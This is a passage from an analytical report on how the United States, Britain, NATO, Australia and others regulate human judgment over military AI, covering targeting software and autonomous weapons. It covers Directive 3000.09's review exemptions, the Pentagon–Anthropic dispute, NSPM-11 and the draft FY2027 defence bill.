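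By then, engineers may have settled the boat's software, its radio links and the number of boats per operator assuming it would carry only containers. One supervisor in Hawaii might manage 20 boats that need attention once an hour, but not 20 guns that may each need stopping within seconds. An easy precaution would be to record what each vehicle's safety approval assumed about its cargo, sensors and weapons, and to require a new approval when any of these changes.

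## United States policy on human judgment over military AI

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, applies to an autonomous supply boat once it is armed. The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. It allows weapons that choose their own targets but sets conditions for building and using them, and it is much stricter about them than about software that proposes targets to a person.

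### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It doesn't define "appropriate". A single definition would be hard to write, because the directive covers both a ship's gun that has seconds to hit an incoming missile and a drone that searches for rocket launchers near a village.

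Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any launcher it finds within ten square kilometres over the next half hour. The commander has judged the area, the time and the type of target, but won't see the particular launcher before the drone attacks it. That may be an appropriate level of judgment in an empty desert but probably isn't among orchards and water tankers. The directive leaves that decision to the officials and officers who apply it.

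The rule is also about design, so a drone could meet it with a screen that shows the operator everything relevant, even if the operator never looks. Other parts of the directive cover conduct. People who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must do so with "appropriate care", and the armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require operators to check the software's identification against a second source.

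Its limits on time and place are more exact. A weapon must complete an attack within a period and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. This would help with the tank formation that scatters while a swarm of drones is on its way, provided someone drew the area tightly enough. If the enemy were jamming the link, the drones couldn't get instructions and would have to break off.

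### Screens and tests

The operator's screen must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.

Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab school strike. If Maven made no such check, an on-screen notice saying so could have corrected them. The directive's rule about showing who does what is meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, but it applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover Maven.

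Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. For a drone that hunts launchers, this would mean flying it against crews who hide their launchers under tarpaulins. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Once a weapon is in service, the armed forces must monitor whether changes to it or its surroundings call for more tests. A move from Afghanistan to the Philippines, where Maven's detectors did much worse, would be an obvious example.

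The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and poor interaction between people and machines. Designers therefore have to allow for an operator who trusts a wrong label too readily. They have to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. They don't have to reach the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

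### Which weapons need senior review

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs *senior review*, the approval of top Pentagon officials, before formal development and again before it goes into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must do so before it goes into service.

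At the development stage, the officials check whether the design will allow enough human judgment, keep attacks within the intended time and area, and account for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. They also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions and that operators understand its limits. Lawyers must also have completed a full review, and someone must be ready to monitor for changes that could cause failures.

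There are four kinds of exemption, which work out as follows for some typical weapons:

| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a launcher an officer has selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Drone that can attack any launcher it finds in an area | Yes |
| The same drone with an extra mode in which an operator selects each launcher | Yes, because one of its modes is autonomous |
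| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No, because it defends against objects in an urgent attack |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking an uncrewed boat | No, for a similar reason |
| Either gun, set to fire at people | Yes, because the exemptions for defence cover only objects |
| Automatic jammer that disables drones without physical force | No, because it is non-lethal and acts on objects |

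The drone with two modes resembles Anduril's Altius, which the company has described in both ways. Such a drone wouldn't be exempt just because its operator habitually approves every attack. However, the directive's test is whether a mode is *intended* to be autonomous, so a drone that could technically select targets may still be exempt if nobody intends to use it that way. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption.

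A weapon's developers must document why they think it is exempt. A working group of officials advises them if they ask. If the developers wrongly put a weapon in an exempt category, the three top officials may therefore never see it.

Some autonomous weapons can also be used before the review is complete. Units can try a weapon in exercises and experiments without the second approval, which is for operational use. In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The waiver doesn't remove the human-judgment rule or the duty to test, which are in a different part of the directive. Congress included a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

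### Five principles and ten projects

The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles. Like the AI in a supply truck, it must be traceable and governable. It must also be *responsible*, meaning that staff exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI; *equitable*, meaning that the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias; and *reliable*, meaning that it has well-defined uses and is tested for them throughout its life.

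For a launcher detector, reliability is probably the most demanding of these. If developers trained and tested the detector in a desert, its well-defined use is in deserts, and a unit that takes it into a jungle has no evidence that it is reliable there. Equitable treatment is harder to apply. It might mean checking whether the detector mistakes farmers' trucks for launchers more often in one region than in another.

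In 2021 a Pentagon memo turned the principles into six tenets for running AI projects, which include verification and real-time monitoring. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, published a review of how projects follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed ten officials from among more than 300 AI projects, each working on a different weapon or tool. Some of the ten systems identify targets or process surveillance. Most officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

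Ten projects can't represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage, when it may be too soon to plan monitoring. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which could be a good sign, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked. But the lack of staff is a problem for all the projects. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division received authority in 2023 to hire ten people, had filled only three posts by February 2026, and was unlikely to fill the rest.

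Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. They aren't rules, though developers understood them to be important.

### Targeting software outside senior review

Suppose software identifies a launcher in drone video, ranks it first among 50 possible targets and recommends a rocket battery to attack it. An analyst accepts the identification, an officer approves the strike, and the battery fires a guided rocket.

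The software needs no senior review because the directive excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons. The rocket is part of a weapon system, but it attacks only a target that an operator selected, so it is at most semi-autonomous and also exempt. The strike can therefore go ahead without senior review of either, although software did almost everything before the approval.

The rocket counts as semi-autonomous because the officer approves it, whether that takes an hour or two seconds. The whole process stays outside senior review even if the officer presses "accept" on every recommendation without studying the video.

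Leaving such software out of senior review keeps the process manageable, since three top officials couldn't review every database, map and message that contributes to a strike. The law of war still binds the officer, and the rocket still needs testing and a legal review. But a flaw in targeting software can affect thousands of strikes with many different weapons, not only the missions that use one drone. By that measure, the software deserves more scrutiny than many of the weapons that need senior review.

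The CSIS study *Defining Autonomy* proposed that the Pentagon treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's rules on user interfaces, testing and operator training would then apply to it. Developers would have to show users what the software does and doesn't check, and test it against an enemy who hides launchers.

The proposal might still not lead to senior review. The combined system would be semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects each target, and semi-autonomous systems are exempt. The Pentagon would also have to remove that exemption for large targeting systems, or decide when an approval is too cursory to count as selecting a target. The directive leaves some room for the second option because it defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement. If the software identified the launcher and the officer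 only agreed, one could argue that the software selected it.

### What doctrine adds for operators

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack, so it covers staff who use Maven as well as crews who fire weapons. The version approved in April 2026 is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know it mainly from the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

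The revision warns staff not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for following the law of armed conflict. The revision also includes new guidance on reducing civilian harm, though it is unclear whether any of it reflects the war with Iran.

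This advice is sound but general for an analyst with 244 alerts to review. A warning against over-reliance is useful if the analyst knows how much reliance is too much, which depends on the detector's error rate and on what else there is to check. The doctrine suggests that AI could help by comparing data from several platforms to corroborate what one of them collected. That works if the sources are independent rather than all based on the same old record.

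The doctrine also anticipates weapons with much less human involvement. It says the armed forces may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't provide them.

The Pentagon's public assurances are firmer than either document. In June an official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". A Defense Department official repeated the assurance in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* and attributed it partly to Directive 3000.09. But the directive defines weapons that attack without further human intervention and sets up a process for approving them, so it doesn't require a human in the loop. The assurance may still describe current practice, depending on which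 decisions count as critical.

More detailed instructions would have to come from the Army or the Marine Corps. The directive requires the services to write tactics and training that explain a weapon's limits to its operators. No comparable Army or Marine Corps guidance appears to be public for people who check Maven's detections, so it is hard to tell what new users learn about when to distrust a detection.

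### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". As part of this effort, the department wanted AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their products. A company that agrees can no longer set its own limits on what the armed forces do with its software.

The remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, which are easier to change than the law. The directive's human-judgment standard is a policy, so a use that violates it might still be lawful. If the Pentagon later relaxed the directive, a vendor that had relied on it would have no contractual ground to object.

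Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government then blacklisted the company as a "supply chain risk", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Yet NDTV notes that Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks and supporting operations against Iran.

Anthropic gave two reasons for its position on weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. As models improve, the first reason could no longer apply, and tests could show when, but the second doesn't depend on how good the models are.

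The government argues that elected leaders and commanders should decide how to fight, not a company's executives. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 stresses that troops need to know their tools will be available in a conflict. If a supplier could withdraw a model during a war, a headquarters that uses it to sort thousands of detections might lose it during an operation.

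The Pentagon and Anthropic differ less about present practice than their dispute suggests. If a human really is in the loop for every critical decision, the Pentagon would give up little today by accepting Anthropic's limit on weapons. But it would lose an option that the armed forces may need later, according to the April doctrine. The directive also lets officials approve an autonomous weapon after senior review, whereas Anthropic's limit would keep Claude out of the weapon even then.

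The dispute became a legal battle, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A court can decide whether the government treated a supplier lawfully without deciding how much human judgment an attack needs.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11 (EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). The White House directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.

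As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

These rules protect commanders from losing a tool without warning, but they can also slow the response to a fault. Soldiers can still work with developers to improve Maven's algorithms, and switch them off when accuracy falls. But if a company's engineers discover that a new version of their model confuses launchers with water tankers, they can't withdraw it themselves and have to persuade an official to act. The armed forces therefore need people who understand such a warning, but seven of the ten posts in the Responsible AI Division are empty.

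The memorandum covers safeguards as well as speed. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to propose standard test methods and set up a training curriculum on what AI can and can't do. Critics doubt how much the safeguards will achieve. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the memorandum promises rigorous oversight without specifying who would carry it out. Tsotniashvili, a critic, told the journal that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

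The memorandum's main effect on human control should come through the directive. The secretary of defence, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, had 90 days to issue an updated version and must review it every year. The update must respect the chain of command and the memorandum's policies. The White House text never mentions human judgment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that attacks unless someone stops it could meet that definition if someone is able to stop it in time.

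The 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated directive appears to have become public by 4 December 2026, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force. That version was cleared for public release, so an update would probably be published too. But the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, so officials may have finished an update without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which may contain some of the new rules.

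Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the update would contain. He fears that taking humans out of decisions on force will make it easier to kill people and to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the existing text can accommodate new technology and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But reliability does not ensure human judgment, and Horowitz would also like Congress to write the human role in decisions on force into law.

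### The defence bill

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee completed its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft, which would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires only that systems be designed to allow this. Under the draft, commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

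The draft then lists what systems have to provide. Applied to a system that finds launchers in drone video, the criteria might work like this:

| Criterion | What it could mean in practice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | An analyst reviews every alert | How many alerts one analyst gets, and how long each review takes |
| A way to intervene or terminate | An officer can cancel a strike after approving it | Whether anyone looks again before the rocket lands |
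| Fail-safes that allow manual control | The unit can switch off the detector and carry on | Whether staff still know how to work without it |
| Adequate monitoring data | The analyst sees how often alerts in this district are wrong | What counts as adequate |
| Records of target-selection data and logic | A log keeps the image, the score and the reason for the recommendation | Who may read it, and whether it shows what the reviewer did |

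NOTUS notes that the draft doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. The five criteria in the table set requirements only for the machine, so an analyst could spend two seconds on each alert even if the system met all of them. The records would at least make such quick reviews easier to discover, as similar records would have in Gaza, where outsiders still rely on an officer's account of 20-second reviews.

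It is less clear whether the rules would cover decision-support tools. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. A court or a Pentagon lawyer might read that as applying only to weapons. NOTUS describes the same ban as covering the planning of attacks. If that reading is the better one, the ban would cover much of what Maven does.

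The committee also wants a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful because they are usually more common than disasters. If an officer notices at the last minute that the detector has labelled a water tanker as a launcher, other units could learn about the fault from the repository. But a strike like the one at Minab might not appear there if officials conclude that the software worked as designed and that people gave it bad data.

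Other parts of the draft would write the directive's review process into law and set standards for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. The draft would also restrict the use of AI to track people in the United States. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

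Much of the text comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. A Senate vote to begin debate on the whole defence bill failed on 14 July, but Democrats cited Iran and the bill's overall funding rather than this text. The House passed its own version on 22 July. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, it includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. Both versions have some kind of incident reporting, so that part seems the most likely to survive.

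The bill had no final text by early December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned on 17 November that the bill's future was uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* says that on 2 December negotiations were in their final stage and party leaders were reportedly considering attaching the bill to a government funding bill. If the two chambers don't agree before the new Congress meets in January, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to start again.

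### A command for autonomous warfare

While the rules remain unsettled, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. The department is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, propose a commander to the president by 7 January, and have an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

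A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and the Senate's draft defence bill would provide for one. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The command's stated mission is to build uncrewed systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. Vincent's account of the one-page memo mentions no role for the command in overseeing human judgment, though other Pentagon policies would still apply to the command.

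Under the Senate draft, the command would train forces, develop doctrine and have a role in using the weapons. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) quotes a committee staff member as saying the command would also get "some test and evaluation authorities". Testers near the units could speed up repairs to a faulty detector. But a headquarters under pressure to field drones by a deadline has a reason to accept weak results, so the independent test office and the proposed cut to its budget both matter.

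Voice of America's *Глава Пентагону оголосив про створення командування автономної війни, враховуючи досвід України* reports that Hegseth said in his speech that Ukraine's experience shows no single type of drone wins wars, and that armed forces need a system built to adapt as fast as possible. This will be hard to combine with the current senior review process, because an autonomous weapon needs new approvals whenever its algorithms or targets change substantially. A drone that gets new target-recognition software every month could need 12 rounds of review a year. Reviewers would have to work much faster than they do for a conventional weapon, or the Pentagon would have to treat most updates as too small to need new approval.

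## How other armed forces define human control

The American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover unarmed supply trucks or most targeting software, but British policy covers both. When Britain launched its military AI strategy in June 2022, its examples included resupply systems that keep people out of danger and software that guides soldiers using hours of footage from small drones, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future of UK Defence Artificial Intelligence Launched*. NATO and Australia have shorter texts that state principles and leave most of the detail to commanders and national ministries.

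### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can supervise such a weapon in real time, or control it by setting limits on how it operates. For example, the ministry says a warship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than anyone could react.

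The ministry also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, but this promise is narrow. Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone that attacks any rocket launcher it finds within ten square kilometres is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review. British officials could regard the commander's choice of area, time and target type as context-appropriate involvement, in which case the drone wouldn't be fully autonomous by the British definition. Article 36 had made a similar complaint about a minister's promise in 2013.

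Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Merel Ekelhof, the scholar who looks for human control across the whole targeting process, were both members of the ministry's AI ethics panel in 2022. But the panel only advises, and it did not help write the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee concluded that the UK government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* reports that the committee asked for a working definition of autonomous weapons and for meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life. The government replied that it had already committed to such control. A definition would have been more useful, because it would settle whether the launcher-hunting drone is allowed.

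### Who approves a British AI system

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sets out the detailed rules. They cover software that detects objects in surveillance footage, logistics planning tools and all autonomous systems, armed or not, but exclude search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of office software. The ministry wants people to be involved throughout an autonomous system's life to achieve "meaningful human control over the operation and effects" of that system. This standard therefore applies to a driverless supply truck, although most writers on meaningful human control discuss it only for weapons.

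Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
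| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

AI that contributes to the use of force gets "special attention", but its developers only have to refer it to the ministry's central AI policy unit if the risk is high enough.

In the American system, a weapon's category determines whether it needs senior review. Britain uses risk ratings instead, so targeting software could go to a minister if it is risky enough, and so could an uncrewed boat armed with missiles. The British approach seems a better way to direct senior officials' attention, provided that the ratings are right.

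The ratings may often be too low for systems that rely on a human check, because they cover only the risk that remains when the safeguards are "working as intended". On the loose setting in the earlier example, a launcher detector raises 199 false alarms a day. If the project team assumes that an analyst will catch 95 per cent of them, about ten get through, and the team might call the risk moderate. If the analyst catches only half, about 100 get through. The project might then need a minister's approval, but the Army would already have approved it. The team should therefore have to measure how well analysts perform this check before it counts them as a safeguard.

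Outsiders can't check how teams arrive at their ratings. The assessment toolkit is in the second part of JSP 936, which is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a tool developed with the ministry's science laboratory.

The UK Ministry of Defence called its rules an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet. A year later, its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described their implementation as "at a formative stage". Seventeen organisations, from the Royal Navy to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, had each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers set up oversight and sign an annual statement, but they don't test or certify systems. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

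### A British policy under review

Britain's defence ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it thought they were out of date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. In May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports that he considered this compatible with existing policy.

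The 2022 policy does not require humans always to choose targets, because it accepts limits set in advance as a form of human involvement. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) nevertheless describes officials as considering whether to lift such a requirement. Carns is therefore probably right about the wording. The review could still matter a great deal if it leads commanders to rely on preset limits for drones that hunt vehicles near villages, as well as for missile defence. Another minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement (reported in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*), which is consistent with either that wider use or no change.

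The argument from adversaries is strongest where a person can't physically react in time, and weaker where the problem is jamming. In May 2026 Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, and TecnoAndroid mentions Russian jamming of the drones' autonomous systems as one possible explanation. If so, the interference that cuts off the operator may also cause errors in the software that is supposed to take over.

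### NATO's principles

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, and in 2024 it revised the strategy that contains them. The best-known principle, as The Cove quotes it, commits members to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to clear human responsibility. The other five cover lawfulness, traceability, reliability, bias and "governability", and largely match the Pentagon's principles.

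NATO's principles cover both the AI it uses, including the Maven Smart System it bought in 2025, and the AI its members develop. They are political commitments, so no court enforces them, and each government decides for itself what "appropriate" means. A British officer at a NATO headquarters must also follow British rules, and the UK Ministry of Defence considers its own principles closely aligned with NATO's.

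NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board may offer a more practical form of common control. When Britain published JSP 936, the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could let members rely on one another's tests instead of repeating them all. The certificate would have to state where the tests took place, because a detector's accuracy depends heavily on terrain.

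### Australia's policy and an officer's proposals

Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires that AI be lawful, that its users follow principles based on the country's values, and that the controls on it be proportionate to the risk. The policy also restates Australia's treaty obligation to review the legality of new weapons. An Australian officer writing for The Cove calls it the right policy but says it doesn't define the standard a commander has to meet when approving a target recommended by AI.

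The article proposes that the armed forces write that standard as a grid, with five targeting phases, three decision speeds and three roles for the AI. That would require 45 procedures, one for each cell, which may be too many for anyone to remember under pressure, although a particular unit might need only four or five.

Until such a standard exists, the author wants units to try procedures of their own. Besides the spoken check and the second reviewer, these include a set of five questions for the legal officer:

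- Can we tell that the target is lawful from what we have verified, without relying on the AI?
- Is the expected harm to civilians proportionate?
- Where did the data come from, and is there any warning attached to it?
- Do Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike?
- What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

The first question is the most valuable because an honest "no" shows that everyone is relying on the software. But the article's scenario gives the lawyer only 30 seconds, or six seconds per question, so the questions would have to be answered before the recommendation arrives. A unit could ask the staff who prepare the target the first four questions, then ask only about changes at the final call.

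The author also wants a record, after each strike, of the model used, its confidence score and what people verified. Another proposal would repeat the legal review of a decision-support tool when its developer retrains or replaces the model. This could catch a faulty update, but frequent updates would strain the legal review, as they would strain American senior review.

### An analyst and a supply supervisor under the three texts

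Suppose an analyst accepts a label that identifies a vehicle in an orchard as a launcher, while a supervisor watches a driverless truck carry ammunition to a platoon. The British rules would help the analyst most. Developers must define the conditions in which the detector works and show that it meets its performance targets under those conditions. Any report based on its output must state that AI helped to produce it, so the commander would at least know where the label came from. Where AI replaces people, the ministry must also consider whether the old performance targets still apply. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects less accurately than analysts did, so a similar detector could hardly replace them if the targets stayed the same.

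Other duties in JSP 936 are weaker. Where software advises an operator, the project team *should* identify alternative sources of information. In British defence publications, "should" means recommended practice and "must" means an obligation. A team could therefore comply with JSP 936 and still give the analyst nothing to compare with the yellow box.

The British rules require developers of the supply truck to decide how it responds to situations it wasn't designed for, and to analyse how it could fail. If the army buys a civilian self-driving truck, testers must find out how its performance changes in military conditions, including enemy interference. A lost radio link would presumably be one of the first things to test. The rules don't specify whether a truck that loses its link should stop on an open road or carry on.

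| Text | Analyst accepting the launcher | Supervisor watching the truck | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, JSP 936 | Named people responsible, tests in stated conditions, training on the software's limits | The same duties, with tests of failures and enemy interference | How long to spend on each alert, and how many trucks one person may watch |
| NATO principles | Appropriate judgment and care, clear responsibility, traceable methods | The same, with a way to switch off a truck that misbehaves | Who decides what is appropriate, and what happens if a member ignores it |
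| Australia, March 2026 policy | Lawful use, values-based principles, proportionate controls | The same three requirements | What the analyst or commander must verify before accepting the machine's advice |

None of the three texts would stop an analyst from accepting the label after 20 seconds. The British text would make it easiest to show afterwards that something had gone wrong, because the organisation should have records of the expected error rate and of who was responsible for the detector.

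"Context" can cover both a person's role and their surroundings. The UK Ministry of Defence explains context-appropriate involvement in terms of the legal obligations attached to each person's role. An analyst helps others meet the duty to verify targets. The supervisor of a resupply truck has no such duty but must still avoid running people over. One person watching ten trucks could therefore be appropriate on an empty track, but would be hard to defend in a town.

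### France, Israel, Ukraine and China

France makes a distinction similar to Britain's but states it more explicitly. In 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those that could change their own rules of operation without a commander's approval. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions if a commander limits their task, time and area. The French government has made the same distinction in talks at the United Nations. France could also permit the drone that hunts launchers within ten square kilometres.

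China defines the autonomous weapons it opposes so narrowly that the definition would rule out very little. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, one with a working off switch would not qualify. China described acceptable weapons as those that always remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time. The paper is about weapons, so it gives no guidance on an analyst's software or an unarmed truck, and there is little public evidence of how Chinese officers apply it.

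Israel's public account of its targeting software comes largely from the army's replies to journalists. The Cove quotes the IDF as saying in 2024 that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". This describes a purpose but sets no standard for officers to meet. It is consistent with both a careful examination of the intelligence and the 20-second checks that an Israeli source described in Gaza.

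In Ukraine, reported practice goes further than the Ministry of Defence's description of AI as a way to shorten each stage of the kill chain. TecnoAndroid reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can search for preset types of military target without human confirmation, and Semafor says that drones increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. Neither outlet says how often this happens. A Ukrainian commander could argue that a person chose the target type and area beforehand, a kind of involvement that British policy allows.

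### When allies share one targeting system

In the scenario in The Cove, an ally's software recommends one of seven targets with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff have spent 16 hours building the file, and the Australian commander has never met them. The commander has 90 seconds to decide and asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

Formally, an Australian commander using an ally's software must apply Australia's standard, because the commander answers to Australian law, but can apply it only to what the software shows. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise says that it will always apply British legal and ethical rules to AI it uses abroad. The allies' treaty obligations also differ slightly. Australia and Britain are parties to Additional Protocol I, which contains the detailed duty to take precautions in attack. The United States is not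 a party, though it accepts similar duties under customary law.

One obstacle is that allies can misread each other's alerts and labels even when everyone follows their own country's rules. Suppose an American unit puts its launcher detector on a loose setting, which makes most of the alerts false, because it always sends a second drone to look. A British analyst who doesn't know about the second drone might trust the alerts far too much and mark a vehicle "confirmed". An Australian officer might then take "confirmed" to mean that someone has compared the video with another source.

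The allies could avoid this misunderstanding without agreeing on a common standard. Each nomination could include a short record of the threshold, the sources that people checked and the country whose procedure they followed. An officer from a country with stricter rules could then ask for the missing check or refuse. Coalitions already let national representatives refuse air strikes that would break their country's rules, a power known as the "red card". The red card keeps a country's own aircraft out of a strike, but an ally may still use that country's drone video to carry out the same attack.

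British rules are stricter about using an ally's AI or data than about sharing Britain's own. When British forces use an ally's AI or data, the responsible officer *must* be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own, the officer *should* be satisfied "as far as possible" that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The difference is understandable, because a government has less influence over what an ally does with shared software. However, a detector built to British standards can then be used by a headquarters that reviews its alerts much less carefully.

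Even the stricter rule, Britain's JSP 936, will be hard to follow. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that on 24 August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. JSP 936 requires developers to record where training data came from, starting with its collection, but some of those records will be missing if thousands of drone crews filmed the footage during a war. Developers would also have to check that footage of Russian launchers in Ukrainian fields is relevant to wherever British forces expect to fight.

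Britain's dependence on American technology makes the problem worse. According to War on the Rocks, British evaluators' access to American companies' models relies on trust and goodwill, and some policymakers worry about a "kill switch" that could cut off a tool during an operation. A model that changes unnoticed might be more dangerous than one that stops. The White House memorandum of June 2026 protects American forces against such changes, but a British headquarters using the same software would need its own agreement to be told about them, and staff who could repeat the tests.

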